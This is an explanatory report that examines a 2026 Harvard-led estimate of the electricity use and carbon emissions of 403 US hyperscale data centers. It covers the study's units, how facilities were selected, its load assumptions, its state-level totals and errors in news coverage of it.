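# The 2026 Harvard-led estimate of electricity use and carbon emissions at 403 US hyperscale data centers

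## What the study reported and the units needed to read it

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data for people elsewhere. The largest class, hyperscale data centers, have electrical capacities in the tens of megawatts. Big cloud and internet companies run their own or rent them from landlords who build for such tenants. These centers support online shops, social networks, scientific computing, and the training and everyday use of large AI models.

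A Harvard-led team estimated that 403 hyperscale data centers in the United States used 82 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity between May 2024 and April 2025, and attributed 25.7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide (CO2) to that use. The team published the estimate in *Nature Sustainability* on 16 November 2026.

*The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (2026), whose senior author is the Harvard biostatistician Francesca Dominici, estimates electricity use and CO2 emissions from a model. The team could not observe how hard each building was running, so it modeled a range of operating levels. Across that range, estimated electricity use is 68 to 99 TWh, or 1.5 to 2.2% of all US electricity, with a central value of 1.8%. The associated CO2 emissions are 21 to 31 million metric tons.

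According to National Geographic's *The Most Powerful Data Centers Use as Much Electricity* (2026), fossil-fuel plants generated about 54% of the electricity (38% from natural gas and 15% from coal), nuclear plants 21%, and hydropower, solar, wind and other renewables about a quarter. Four states account for more than half of the electricity use: Virginia (about 21 TWh), Oregon (11 TWh), Ohio (9 TWh) and Iowa (7 TWh). Virginia has 142 of the 403 buildings.

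The 1.8% share may be slightly low. It implies a national total of roughly 4,560 TWh, given the data centers' 82 TWh. *Sales and Direct Use of Electricity to Ultimate Customers*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), shows that final users received about 3,900 TWh in each year from 2014 to 2017. Use has grown since then, but probably not by the 18% needed to reach 4,560 TWh, so the data centers' share of final use is likely nearer 2%. Their share of a larger total, such as all the electricity that power plants generate, would be closer to 1.8%.

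The team did not measure health effects, which it has left for its next project. It also could not separate the electricity used for AI from that used for ordinary cloud computing, because operators do not disclose what the computers in each building are used for.

### Where the study came from

Dominici's laboratory, at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, traces air pollution back to its sources. A 2023 *New York Times* investigation of bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses of computers to earn digital coins, led the group to write a paper on that industry's pollution. When the AI boom began, the group asked the same questions about data centers, a much bigger set of buildings, to find out how much electricity they use and what power plants burn to supply it.

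Dominici writes that nobody could say precisely how much electricity hyperscale data centers use or how much carbon they emit. There was no authoritative public list of the centers, and operators rarely publish their buildings' locations or power use. So the team built its own inventory and checked every building against satellite images. It chose not to rely on the companies' sustainability reports, and it made its code public.

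The lead author is Gianluca Guidi, a data scientist at Harvard. Besides Guidi and Dominici, the study has seven authors, including researchers from the IMT School in Lucca and from UCLA. Three of the seven work in industry, one each at the energy consultancy Aurora Energy Research, the mapping company Environmental Systems Research Institute, and Baxtel, a firm that sells information about data centers. Baxtel's database was also a source for the inventory.

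The study went through several versions, and their numbers differ a good deal. An early preprint (a paper posted before a journal publishes it), *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), covered 2,132 US data centers between September 2023 and August 2024. The team then narrowed its focus to hyperscale centers. In a February 2026 draft, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues estimated CO2 emissions at more than 52 million tons.

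The June 2026 preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), had the same electricity figures as the journal version but put emissions at 37 to 54 million metric tons of CO2. The journal version replaced that range with much lower totals, so anyone who quotes an emissions figure from this project should check which version it comes from.

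Outside reaction was mostly favorable. Borenstein and McDermott (2026) asked several experts in climate, energy and AI about the study for *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, an Associated Press report published the same day. The experts thought the conclusions were realistic and modeling was a reasonable approach given how little the companies reveal.

### Power, energy and tons

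Power is the rate at which a building uses electricity. For a large building, it is measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. Energy is the total electricity used over time, so a building that draws 1 MW for one hour uses 1 megawatt-hour (MWh). Annual figures for a state or an industry usually use terawatt-hours. One terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours, or a billion of the kilowatt-hours (kWh) on a household bill.

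The team estimated that the 403 buildings used 82 TWh of electricity in a year, or about 0.2 TWh each. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of about 23 MW per building. The average capacity, the most power a building's electrical infrastructure can deliver, was 39.9 MW according to the June preprint. The team calculated electricity use by multiplying each building's capacity by an assumed average load, rather than from meter readings. Varying that assumption produced the range of 68 to 99 TWh.

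Downing (2026), *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity*, correctly uses terawatt-hours, a unit of energy, in the article's summary, but the headline uses terawatts, a unit of power. Together, the 403 data centers drew an average of about 9,400 MW, or 0.0094 terawatts, so the headline is too high by a factor of 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

Unit errors can also understate a figure. The Wisconsin Energy Institute's *2024 was the dawn of Wisconsin's solar era* gives the state's annual generation first as 65.6 gigawatt-hours and then, correctly, as 65,600,000 megawatt-hours, or 65.6 TWh. The first figure is too small by a factor of 1,000.

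Household equivalents are correct, but they depend on how much electricity a home is assumed to use. Borenstein and McDermott write that 82 TWh would power nearly 7 million homes for a year, or about 12,000 kWh per home. The Wisconsin institute puts the typical Wisconsin household's use at about 8,400 kWh a year. At that rate, 82 TWh would power nearly 10 million homes.

Most of a data center's electricity goes to computing and cooling. Servers turn nearly all of the electricity they use into heat, which cooling equipment must remove before it damages the hardware. A smaller amount is lost in the equipment that converts and distributes the power. If 19 of the average building's 23 MW reached the computers, the other 4 MW would run fans, pumps and chillers or be lost as heat in transformers. The study counts all of this electricity because its capacity figures are for the whole facility.

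The climate effect of a building's electricity depends on the power plants that supply it, so the relevant regions are those of the grid. Dozens of balancing authorities run the US grid, each keeping generation equal to demand at every moment within its own territory. These territories mostly don't follow state lines. PJM, the largest in the study, covers most of Virginia and Ohio and extends well beyond them.

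Nobody can trace a kilowatt-hour from a power plant to a server, so the team assigned each data center the average electricity mix of its balancing authority. A data center in Virginia and one in Ohio, both inside PJM, therefore get the same mix, which was about 60% fossil fuel, 33% nuclear and 7% renewables in the June preprint. This also means that emissions listed under Virginia may come from power plants in other states.

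Carbon intensity is the amount of CO2 emitted per unit of electricity, in grams per kilowatt-hour. Dividing the published 25.7 million metric tons by 82 TWh gives about 313 grams. At that rate, a computer that draws one kilowatt for a day uses 24 kWh and accounts for 7.5 kilograms of CO2. Carbon intensity varies widely by place. Dominici reports that it was more than twice as high in Wyoming as in Oregon.

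Dividing emissions by electricity use gives almost the same carbon intensity at both ends of the range (21 million tons over 68 TWh, and 31 million tons over 99 TWh). The published CO2 range therefore seems to reflect only uncertainty about how hard the data centers run, with no visible allowance for error in the grid data.

The coverage gives two totals for the same emissions because it uses two different units. Downing's headline gives 26 million tons of CO2, while PBS News' *400 largest U.S. data centers produced more carbon dioxide in a year* (2026) gives around 28.3 million. The first figure is 25.7 million metric tons, rounded. The second is the same amount in short tons, the unit Americans usually mean by "ton". A metric ton is 1,000 kilograms and a short ton is 2,000 pounds, or about 907 kilograms, so dividing 25.7 million by 0.907 gives 28.3 million. The Associated Press report,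 which PBS News republished, gives the total in both units.

### As much as which state?

News outlets compared the 82 TWh with the electricity use of different states. CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity* compared it with Missouri's use, and National Geographic compared it with Michigan's or Tennessee's. Shah (2026), in the TIME article *Over 400 American AI Data Centers Use As Much Electricity As Wisconsin*, also named Michigan and Indiana in the headline.

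These states use different amounts of electricity. EIA publishes each state's retail sales, which are the electricity that suppliers sell to homes, businesses and factories in a year. EIA's *Michigan Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) lists 99.0 TWh, and its *Indiana Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) lists 99.2 TWh. For Tennessee, the June preprint gives about 100 TWh, based on EIA's state data. Wisconsin's 2024 consumption comes from the Wisconsin Energy Institute, with the unit corrected. The Missouri entry below is a rough match from CBS News, not an official statistic.

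| State | Electricity used in a year | Scenario it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 68.9 TWh | Lowest (68 TWh) |
| Missouri | Roughly 82 TWh, by CBS News's comparison | Central (82 TWh) |
| Michigan | 99.0 TWh | Highest (99 TWh) |
| Indiana | 99.2 TWh | Highest (99 TWh) |
| Tennessee | About 100 TWh | Highest (99 TWh), or just above it |

The study's central estimate of 82 TWh is about 83% of Michigan's electricity use, so Downing's "more than 80%" is right. The headline *Just 400 US Data Centers Use More Electricity Than Michigan* (2026), from the news digest of the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), is wrong because the total would only equal the state's even if every building ran at the highest load the team considered. TIME's headline covers both ends of the range by citing Wisconsin and Michigan, whose electricity use differs by 30 TWh, but the study's data cannot support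 its label "AI data centers".

Dominici limits the comparison to the upper estimate, writing that it approaches the consumption of Indiana, Michigan and Tennessee. The June preprint described the three states' use as comparable to the data centers' total without tying the comparison to a scenario, which may be how the stronger versions of the claim started.

Guidi's remark to National Geographic that "a few hundred buildings are consuming as much as an entire state" is still accurate, but only for some states.

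Edwards (2026), in the Newsweek article *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, lists Denmark, Finland, Nigeria and Venezuela as having used less electricity in 2024 than the study's central estimate for the data centers. The national figures come from Worldometer, a statistics website, not from the countries' own agencies.

### As much CO2 as Denmark?

The comparisons for CO2 are weaker. Dominici told the Associated Press that the total equals the emissions of "an entire state like Michigan or a small European country". The Michigan comparison is far off. According to EIA, the state's power plants alone emitted 54.0 million metric tons in 2024, about twice the study's central total, and that figure excludes cars, furnaces and factories. The February draft's total of 52 million tons was close to the power-plant figure, so the comparison could be left over from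 an earlier version. Or Dominici may have had the electricity comparison in mind.

The comparison with Denmark is harder to settle. Borenstein and McDermott write that the data centers emit more heat-trapping gas than the whole country, a claim PBS News used as its headline. Dominici's own article uses the softer phrase "roughly what a mid-sized country such as Denmark emits". Neither article gives a Danish tonnage, a year or a counting method, and the method matters a lot for Denmark. A territorial count includes only the CO2 released inside the country's borders. Denmark's shipping companies run a very large merchant fleet, and including the fuel they burn at sea would make the total much higher, as would including the emissions from making imported goods.

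"More than Denmark" ranks the data centers' emissions above a country's, but the published range is too wide to support that ranking without a figure for Denmark. The claim would hold in every scenario only if Denmark emitted less than 21 million metric tons. Dominici's "roughly" is safer wording and presumably refers to Denmark's territorial emissions. Even then, the data centers' total covers only the generation of their electricity, whereas a national total also includes road traffic, heating and industry.

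## Which buildings were counted

"Hyperscale" is an industry word with no agreed definition, so the team had to write its own. In the June preprint, Guidi and colleagues count a data center as hyperscale if it meets three conditions:

1. Its operator is a hyperscale cloud or content company, or a colocation company (a landlord that rents out space and power for other firms' computers) that serves such companies "at scale".
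2. Its facility capacity, reported or estimated, is in the tens of megawatts.
3. Its building or campus looks like hyperscale construction, with large modular halls, in aerial images and building maps.

The team set no minimum floor area, because newer AI buildings can fit much more power into the same space. It also didn't specify the minimum capacity that counted as "tens of megawatts." The February draft by Guidi and colleagues was even less precise. It described hyperscale data centers as facilities with an average capacity of 40 MW, but an average can't determine whether a single building qualifies. A map in that draft shows a quarter of the 403 at 21 MW or less. A cutoff just above 21 MW would have removed about 100 facilities, but at most 13% of the total capacity.

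Other sources define hyperscale data centers differently. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) classifies them by operator, counting the large data centers that hyperscale companies run anywhere in the world. According to Digitalisation World's *Hyperscale data centre count hits 1,136*, Synergy includes both owned and leased sites but excludes the small "points of presence" that some companies call cloud data centers. Data Center Dynamics' *What is a hyperscale data center?* also defines them by who builds them and why, describing massive facilities for companies with vast processing and storage needs.

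IBM (2024) sets a minimum of 5,000 servers for a hyperscale data center and adds that such sites can easily cover millions of square feet. If each server draws half a kilowatt, 5,000 need only 2.5 MW, far less than the Harvard-led team had in mind. But a floor-area minimum in the millions of square feet would exclude most of the study's buildings, whose median area is about 20,400 square meters (220,000 square feet).

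### From 675 records to 403

Much of the coverage gives the impression that the researchers found the data centers from space. Edwards writes that they identified the 403 sites using satellite imagery, and Dominici writes that "we went looking from above". The list actually began as a commercial database, as National Geographic correctly reports. The June preprint describes the steps:

1. The data company Baxtel supplied 675 records of US hyperscale data centers, with operators' names, addresses and coordinates. It had a power capacity for 397 of them and a floor area for 392.
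2. The team converted each address into a point on the building's roof or in the middle of its plot. Ordinary geocoding often puts the point on the street, which is no use for picking out a building.
3. It laid these points over OpenStreetMap, a free map with outlines of more than 64 million US buildings, took whichever outline contained the point, and calculated its area.
4. It then reviewed high-resolution aerial and satellite images of each location by hand, looking for large uniform buildings, several structures of similar size, and visible electrical equipment.
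5. It kept a facility if the point, the outline and the image all fitted a hyperscale data center. That left 403.

Where Baxtel and the map gave different floor areas, the team used Baxtel's.

The images and maps showed that a plausible building stood at each address and how much ground it covered, but not its power capacity, which came from Baxtel for 397 of the 403 facilities. If Baxtel's capacities were 10% too high, the central estimate would be 7 or 8 TWh too high. The published range does not account for such an error, because it varies only the load.

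*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes using satellite images and permits to independently verify power capacity and construction progress. But checking individual sites this way is slow, and the hub covered 13 of the largest US AI data centers at launch, compared with 403 data centers in the Harvard-led estimate.

The OpenStreetMap data were released on 29 March 2024, about a month before the study period began, so they could be missing buildings that went up later. The map outlines also show only the ground a building covers, which is half the floor area of a two-story building. Both problems affect floor area, but the electricity total uses floor area only for the six facilities with no capacity figure from Baxtel.

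### The six estimated capacities

The team estimated the capacity of these six with a model trained on the facilities with known capacity. Its inputs were floor area, climate type and balancing authority. The model, a set of gradient-boosted regression trees, sorts buildings with a series of simple splits, such as whether they exceed some floor area or are inside PJM, and predicts a capacity for each resulting group. It then adds more trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

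Floor area should be the strongest predictor of a building's power use. The team found an average of about 1,625 watts per square meter after removing outliers, so a building of 16,000 square meters would use about 26 MW. Climate matters because cooling takes more power in hot places, and the balancing authority is a proxy for other regional differences.

The usual way to test such a model is to hide some of the known capacities, predict them, and compare. R² measures how much of the variation among buildings the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. The team got quite different scores depending on which buildings it hid:

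| Buildings hidden from the model | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One random 15% | 0.81 | 8.1 MW |
| A random 15%, repeated | 0.49 | 10.4 MW |
| Whole balancing authorities | 0.67 | 12.3 MW |
| Whole states | 0.61 | 11.8 MW |
| A whole climate type | 0.28 | 13.5 MW |

The 0.81 was evidently a lucky result, and Guidi and colleagues call it illustrative. Oddly, hiding a whole region gives a better R² than hiding random buildings, even though random hiding leaves the model with neighbors to learn from. The team partly attributes this to similar neighbors ending up on both sides of the split, but that normally makes a model look more accurate. A few very large buildings are a likelier cause. R² squares the errors, so a large error on one of them can ruin the score in a test group of about 60. The average error, which isn't squared, is lower for the random splits, as expected.

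The model is mediocre, but it has little effect on the totals. Without the six facilities, the central total falls from 81.8 to 81.0 TWh, about 1%, and the preprint's emissions total also falls by about 1%. Each of the six has an estimated capacity of roughly 26 MW. Even if the model were off by 13.5 MW in the same direction for all six, the national total would change by only about 0.4 TWh. The model would have mattered much more if the team had used it to estimate capacity for the hundreds of facilities that the preprint leaves out.

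### Hard cases

Operators often put several near-identical buildings on one site, and databases count them differently. Data Center Map counts a campus as one facility when the number of buildings is unclear, according to its *About our Data*. A database from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie has separate records for campuses and data centers, and a new row for each expansion announcement, according to Scollard's *Data Center Dataset Schema and Definitions*.

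The third condition in the Harvard-led definition allows a "building or campus", and some of the 403 entries are probably campuses. Wyoming's two facilities use about 0.61 TWh each in the central scenario, which implies a capacity of about 120 MW each. Their floor area averages 18,000 square meters, which gives roughly 6,700 watts per square meter, four times the study's average. Virginia's facilities average the same floor area but only about 29 MW. Baxtel seems to have given the power for a whole campus in Wyoming, while the floor area covers one building on it, although two exceptionally dense buildings would produce the same numbers.

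Listing a campus as a single entry does not distort the electricity total unless its buildings are also listed separately. It does make the phrase "403 buildings" slightly misleading, since the 403 entries may include both campuses and individual buildings.

**Leased space.** A data center that a landlord has built and leased entirely to Amazon or Microsoft counts. A building with one big cloud tenant and fifty small ones is harder to classify, because no number defines "at scale". If it does count, all of its electricity counts, including the small tenants' share. The preprint's introduction doesn't settle the question, since it contrasts hyperscale data centers with colocation ones but includes colocation operators in the hyperscale category a few sentences later. The Uptime Institute, an industry research body, uses the term "hyperscale colocation" for planned campuses of 500 MW or more,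 some of which would also include buildings that cloud companies own.

The second condition concerns how much power the electrical equipment can deliver, so a half-empty building can meet it. Suppose a new 60 MW data center has installed only half its servers and draws 15 MW on average. The central scenario would assume that it draws 58% of 60 MW, or about 35 MW, which is more than double its actual use. The estimate would also count a building that opened in January 2025 as running for a full year of 8,760 hours. The capacity variable in the team's data is named "current_mw", which suggests that it excludes planned expansions, but the equipment already in place can still have capacity for many more servers than are installed.

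The team excluded crypto mines, though a bitcoin mine can draw tens of megawatts, because they use different hardware and cooling and because earlier research, including Guidi's own, had already covered them. If an owner refitted a mine and rented it to a cloud company, it would presumably count from then on.

### The 272 facilities left out

Guidi and colleagues dropped 272 of Baxtel's 675 records, or 40%. They give several possible reasons: rooftop coordinates don't exist everywhere, some images are out of date, an address may belong to the wrong building on a campus, and some data centers may be too new to appear on maps. The team doesn't say how many records it dropped for each reason.

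Whether a data center was included seems to have depended mostly on how much information Baxtel had about it. Baxtel had a capacity for 397 of the original 675 records, and 397 of the final 403 facilities had a known capacity. Unless the match is a coincidence, the review kept every record with a capacity and only 6 of the 278 without one. Checking addresses against maps and aerial images shouldn't produce that pattern, because knowing a building's capacity doesn't make it easier to see. The records without a capacity may also have had vague addresses or listed sites where nothing had been built yet, or the team may have looked harder for floor areas where it already had the capacity.

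The 82 TWh estimate covers only the 403 hyperscale data centers with usable data. Leaving out the others doesn't affect the figure for these 403, but it does mean that 82 TWh is not the total for all US hyperscale data centers, although a photo caption in National Geographic presents it that way. The 403 are also not necessarily the largest, although the PBS News headline calls them "the 400 largest".

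As a national total, 82 TWh is almost certainly too low. The 272 sites the team dropped would add about 55 TWh if they were all working data centers of average size, or about 36 TWh if they were more like the six with estimated capacities. If most of them were unbuilt or not really hyperscale, the team was right to drop them and they would add little. Baxtel tracks planned and unfinished sites, so the 272 may well include some. But there must also be data centers that Baxtel never listed.

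Synergy counted 1,136 hyperscale sites worldwide, and the United States had 54% of global hyperscale capacity at the end of 2024. If it had the same share of sites, it would have about 610, much closer to 675 than to 403. This is only a rough indication because the two counts use different definitions, but the team's own comparison with an International Energy Agency total also suggests that coverage was incomplete.

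The preprint gives no evidence that the missing data centers are small, yet it argues that leaving them out has little effect because large facilities dominate electricity use. One explanation it offers is that some data centers are too new to appear on the maps. Those are likely to be bigger than average, because Synergy Research Group reports that the average capacity of newly opened facilities keeps rising.

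Guidi and colleagues rightly decline to call their total a lower bound. Leaving out some facilities lowers the total, but the load assumed for the others could be too high.

The journalist Emily Atkin went much further on the day of publication, calling the study "almost certainly a massive, massive undercount" because nobody knows how many hyperscale data centers exist. She is probably right about the direction. "Massive" is harder to defend, since the same ignorance about the number of sites makes it impossible to say how large the undercount is. (She also gives the emissions as 31 million metric tons, which is the top of the published range.)

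The missing facilities could skew the estimate of where electricity is used, as well as the total. Guidi and colleagues suggest that Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa probably dominate hyperscale electricity use nationally as much as they do in the sample, but this assumes that the missing facilities have roughly the same geography. Texas may be underrepresented, with 22 facilities in the study against Virginia's 142, a gap of more than six to one. *Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting*, a paper in *Nature Cities*, uses a different commercial list of 4,283 data centers of all kinds and finds 429 in Texas and 667 in Virginia, or about three to two in Virginia's favor. Part of the difference between these ratios is real, because hyperscale companies dominate in Virginia while Texas has a broader mix, but outsiders can't examine the data closely enough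 to tell whether missing Texas facilities explain the rest.

### Can anyone check the list?

A data-use agreement prevents the team from releasing the names, coordinates or capacities of individual data centers, information the team describes as commercially sensitive. A reader who knows that a certain building in Ohio draws 20 MW therefore can't find out whether it is on the list or what capacity Baxtel gave it.

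Gina McCarthy, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, said in a statement quoted by National Geographic that communities need "reliable, independent data" and called the study an important step. The data are independent of the companies' sustainability reports but less so of the industry, since Baxtel gets some of its information directly from data center operators. Its other sources include news reports, satellite images and audits of facilities.

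The team's public repository contains the code, anonymized inputs for the capacity model, synthetic facility data, and totals by state and balancing authority. The real dataset is not public, but researchers can ask to use it in collaboration with the team.

The available data mostly let outsiders check the arithmetic. The synthetic data match the overall spread of each variable, so an outsider can run the whole calculation and look for mistakes in the code. But they contain no real facilities, so they can't be used to find a wrong capacity in the original list. The regional totals can help with that in states with only one or two facilities. Dividing a state's electricity use by 8,760 hours and by the assumed load gives the average capacity, such as 120 MW for Wyoming, which someone with local knowledge could compare with a permit.

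The team treats Baxtel's megawatts as facility capacity, with cooling and losses included, and writes that industry datasets commonly report power this way. This is worth checking, because Synergy measures capacity as "critical IT load", meaning the computers alone. If some of Baxtel's figures also cover only the computers, the study has left out the cooling for those buildings, and their true electricity use could easily be a fifth higher.

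The team checked the capacities by comparing power per square meter with industry figures. Its average of 1,625 watts is close to the 1,743 watts it cites from a Goldman Sachs report. This comparison would reveal capacities that were wrong by a factor of two, but would be unlikely to reveal an error of 20%, and the team calls it only a plausibility check.

Eric Bell, one of the study's authors, founded Baxtel, which supplied the data, in 2015. It began as a hobby project to practice coding and became a business that sells advertising and consulting and takes updates from its users. Baxtel's sales page, *Datasets*, now displays Harvard's name alongside those of energy companies and research institutions. The June preprint gives Bell's affiliation but declares no competing interests. It also repeats, without outside evidence, Baxtel's claim that its "expert researchers" independently verify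 all its information.

Bell has a commercial interest in people trusting Baxtel's data, and the preprint should have declared it, especially as readers can't inspect those data. He has no obvious reason to want the electricity total higher or lower.

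## From rated power to electricity used in a year

Once they had a capacity for each of the 403 facilities, nearly all from Baxtel, Guidi and colleagues needed only one multiplication to turn power into energy:

electricity used in a year (MWh) = facility capacity (MW) × 8,760 hours × u

The load coefficient, u, is a building's average power draw over the year divided by its facility capacity. A building that ran at full capacity all year would have a u of 1. A building with 40 MW of capacity might draw 20 MW on a January night and 27 MW on a July afternoon, when its chillers work hardest. If it averages 23.2 MW over the year, its u is 0.58, the value in the study's central scenario.

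The 403 facilities have an average capacity of 39.9 MW, or about 16,080 MW in total. At full power for 8,760 hours, they would use 140.9 TWh. Multiplying by 0.58 gives 81.7 TWh. The June preprint's figure is 81.8 TWh, and the two differ only because 39.9 is rounded.

The team applied the same u to every building, so the national total depends only on the combined capacity and u. Raising u by 0.01 adds 1.4 TWh, about as much as seven of the buildings use in a year. The team describes the single coefficient as a pragmatic choice, because the data give one capacity per facility and don't separate the computers from the cooling.

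### The four scenarios

The team ran the formula with four values of u, which presumably still lie behind the range that Dominici gives for the journal version.

| u | What it represents | Electricity in a year | Average draw of a 39.9 MW building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Conventional servers, in a building sized for their rated power | 67.7 TWh | 19.2 MW |
| 0.58 | Conventional servers, in a building sized for their measured peak | 81.8 TWh | 23.1 MW |
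| 0.663 | A figure for servers, applied to the whole building | 93.5 TWh | 26.5 MW |
| 0.70 | A fleet with a lot of AI training | 98.6 TWh | 27.9 MW |

The values 0.48 and 0.58 come from Newkirk and colleagues, who built an open-source tool for modeling the flow of power in data centers. The lower value applies when engineers size the building for the servers' rated power, and the higher one when they size it for the measured peak. A server's rated power is the most it could draw according to its manufacturer, and its measured peak is the most it draws in practice. The preprint puts the measured peak at 85% of the rating, so a group of servers rated at 20 MW would peak at about 17 MW. Planning for 20 MW instead of 17 MW results in a bigger electrical system, so the same servers use a smaller fraction of its capacity.

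This choice accounts for the entire 14 TWh difference between the lowest and central scenarios. It is unrelated to AI or to how busy the computers are.

Newkirk and colleagues also modeled buildings that train AI models, which keep their chips busy for long stretches. They got about 0.62 for buildings sized by rated power and 0.75 for buildings sized by measured peak. The Harvard-led team's highest scenario, 0.70, lies between the two, but the preprint doesn't show a calculation for it.

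If every building was sized by measured peak, so that conventional ones run at 0.58 and training ones at 0.75, AI training would need about 70% of total capacity for the fleet to average 0.70. If every building was sized by rated power, even a fleet used only for training would average just 0.62. Guidi and colleagues write that AI-specialized facilities seem to be relatively few. With a fifth of capacity in training, the fleet would average about 0.61 (86 to 87 TWh) if sized by measured peak and 0.51 (about 72 TWh) if sized by rated power. The top of the published range therefore looks unlikely for 2024–25, unless conventional servers were busier than in Newkirk's model.

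The remaining value, 0.663, is based on work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center that estimates the energy use of US data centers. Its researchers estimated that servers in hyperscale data centers run at full power for 48.8% of the time and draw 34.2% of full power for the remaining 51.2%. The average is:

0.488 × 1 + 0.512 × 0.342 = 0.663

This seems to have been the team's main assumption until 2026. In the February draft, Guidi and colleagues put the data centers' share of US electricity at 2.10% or more, and later at 1.8%, for the same 403 facilities and twelve months. They didn't state u in the summary, but it can be calculated from the draft's other numbers. The draft gives emissions of more than 52 million tons of CO2 and a carbon intensity 52% above 369 grams per kilowatt-hour, or about 561 grams. Dividing the emissions by the intensity gives roughly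 93 TWh, which matches a u of 0.663 and none of the other scenarios.

The June preprint still gives the median facility's yearly electricity use as 209 gigawatt-hours, a figure left over from that version. It is the median capacity of 36 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.663. In the central scenario, the median facility would use 183 gigawatt-hours.

### Why a figure for servers is too high for a building

The team lowered its central value because 0.663 applies to servers, while the capacities in its list are for whole buildings. Buildings have additional spare capacity because builders size the cooling for the hottest day of the year, add a safety margin, and often leave room for more servers later.

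For example, suppose a hypothetical building has servers rated at 20 MW in total that, by the Lawrence Berkeley figures, draw 13.3 MW on average. Cooling and electrical losses add 25% over the year, so the building averages 16.6 MW. But its electrical system must be able to supply all the servers at full power on the hottest afternoon, when cooling and losses might add 35%. That takes 27 MW, and a 15% margin brings the capacity to 31 MW. The building's u is then 16.6 ÷ 31, or about 0.53. Applying 0.663 to the 31 MW would give an average draw of 20.6 MW, about a quarter too high.

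Guidi and colleagues, citing Newkirk's modeling, put the overstatement at 9 to 18 percentage points of capacity. That would be 13 to 25 TWh across the 403 facilities. They keep the 0.663 scenario for continuity with earlier work but say it probably overstates the load. Dropping it would not change the published range, because 0.70 is higher.

### The cross-check

The team also calculated u in a second way, which it calls independent. This calculation uses power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.32 means that cooling and losses add 32% to what the computers use. Lei and Masanet estimated PUEs for data centers in different US climates, and the team assigned one to each of eight balancing authorities, which have about nine-tenths of the sample's electricity use between them. The formula is:

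u = 0.59 × PUE ÷ 1.30

The 0.59 is the Lawrence Berkeley server average, recalculated with the 85% ratio for the busy hours (0.488 × 0.85 + 0.512 × 0.342). The 1.30 represents the spare capacity that designers build in.

For PJM, the PUE is 1.32, so u is 0.59 × 1.32 ÷ 1.30, or 0.60. In a PJM building with a capacity of 26 MW, servers rated at 20 MW draw an average of 11.8 MW, and cooling and losses raise that to 15.6 MW. Hot regions have a higher u. It is 0.64 on the main Texas grid, where the PUE is 1.42, and 0.54 in California and the Pacific Northwest. The average for all eight regions, weighted by electricity use, is 0.59, almost the same as the central scenario's 0.58.

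This agreement gives little support to the 0.59 figure, because the check uses 0.59 as an input. The weighted average PUE is about 1.29, and dividing it by 1.30 gives almost 1, so the result is again 0.59. Only the PUEs come from a separate source, and they change the results for individual regions but hardly affect the national average.

The 0.59 isn't independent either. According to the preprint, Newkirk's model also uses the Lawrence Berkeley parameters, so the central scenario and the check share the same estimate of how busy servers are. If servers were at full power 60% of the time instead of 48.8%, the 0.59 would become 0.65, and the central scenario would rise proportionally to about 90 TWh. The check would rise too, so the two would still agree, even though both original figures had been too low.

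Then there is the 1.30, which the preprint calls "illustrative" in one place and "industry-typical" in another, with no source for the number. The team did test how much it matters, by trying 1.20 as well and by switching between rated and measured server power. These are the results, with the electricity totals they imply:

| Server power used | Spare-capacity factor 1.20 | Spare-capacity factor 1.30 |
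|---|---|---|
| Rated | 0.71 (100 TWh) | 0.66 (93 TWh) |
| Measured peak | 0.64 (90 TWh) | 0.59 (83 TWh) |

The team chose the version that gives the lowest of the four results. It rejected the top row because rated power already contains some safety margin, which the factor would count twice. It gives no comparable reason for preferring 1.30 to 1.20. It also didn't test a factor above 1.30. A factor of 1.50 would lower u to 0.51 and the electricity estimate to about 72 TWh.

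It isn't clear what the 1.30 is meant to cover. The preprint describes it as a margin for contingency and future growth, but the team's capacities include cooling, so the formula works only if the 1.30 also covers cooling. In the PJM building, servers that peak at 17 MW need about 22.4 MW with cooling and losses included. A capacity of 26 MW then leaves 3.6 MW for heat waves, breakdowns and expansion, which is tight but possible.

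If the 1.30 is a margin on top of the cooling, the capacity should be 20 × 1.32 × 1.30, or about 34 MW. The PUE then appears in both the draw and the capacity and cancels out, which leaves u at 0.59 ÷ 1.30, or 0.45. That would put annual electricity use at about 64 TWh, below the lowest published scenario.

Switching from rated to measured power raises u in Newkirk's figures, from 0.48 to 0.58, but lowers it in the check, from 0.66 to 0.59. The directions differ because Newkirk and colleagues change the size of the building, while the check keeps the building the same and changes how much power the servers draw. Both calculations can be right, but with a factor of 1.20 or 1.50 their results would not both have been close to 0.58.

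The team describes the check as an "order-of-magnitude calibration" and says that 0.58 is not a measurement. A u from about 0.45 to 0.65 seems defensible on this evidence. The check makes 0.58 plausible but gives little reason to prefer it to 0.52 or 0.63.

### Electricity use by state

Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa together use about 48 TWh in the central scenario, or 59% of the total. The ranges below are each state's central figure scaled to the lowest and highest u. The last column is each state's electricity use divided by its number of facilities, the hours in a year and 0.58.

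| State | Facilities | Central scenario | Lowest to highest scenario | Implied average capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 142 | 21 TWh | 17 to 25 TWh | 29 MW |
| Oregon | 56 | 11 TWh | 9 to 13 TWh | 39 MW |
| Ohio | 38 | 9 TWh | 7 to 11 TWh | 47 MW |
| Iowa | 26 | 7 TWh | 6 to 8 TWh | 53 MW |

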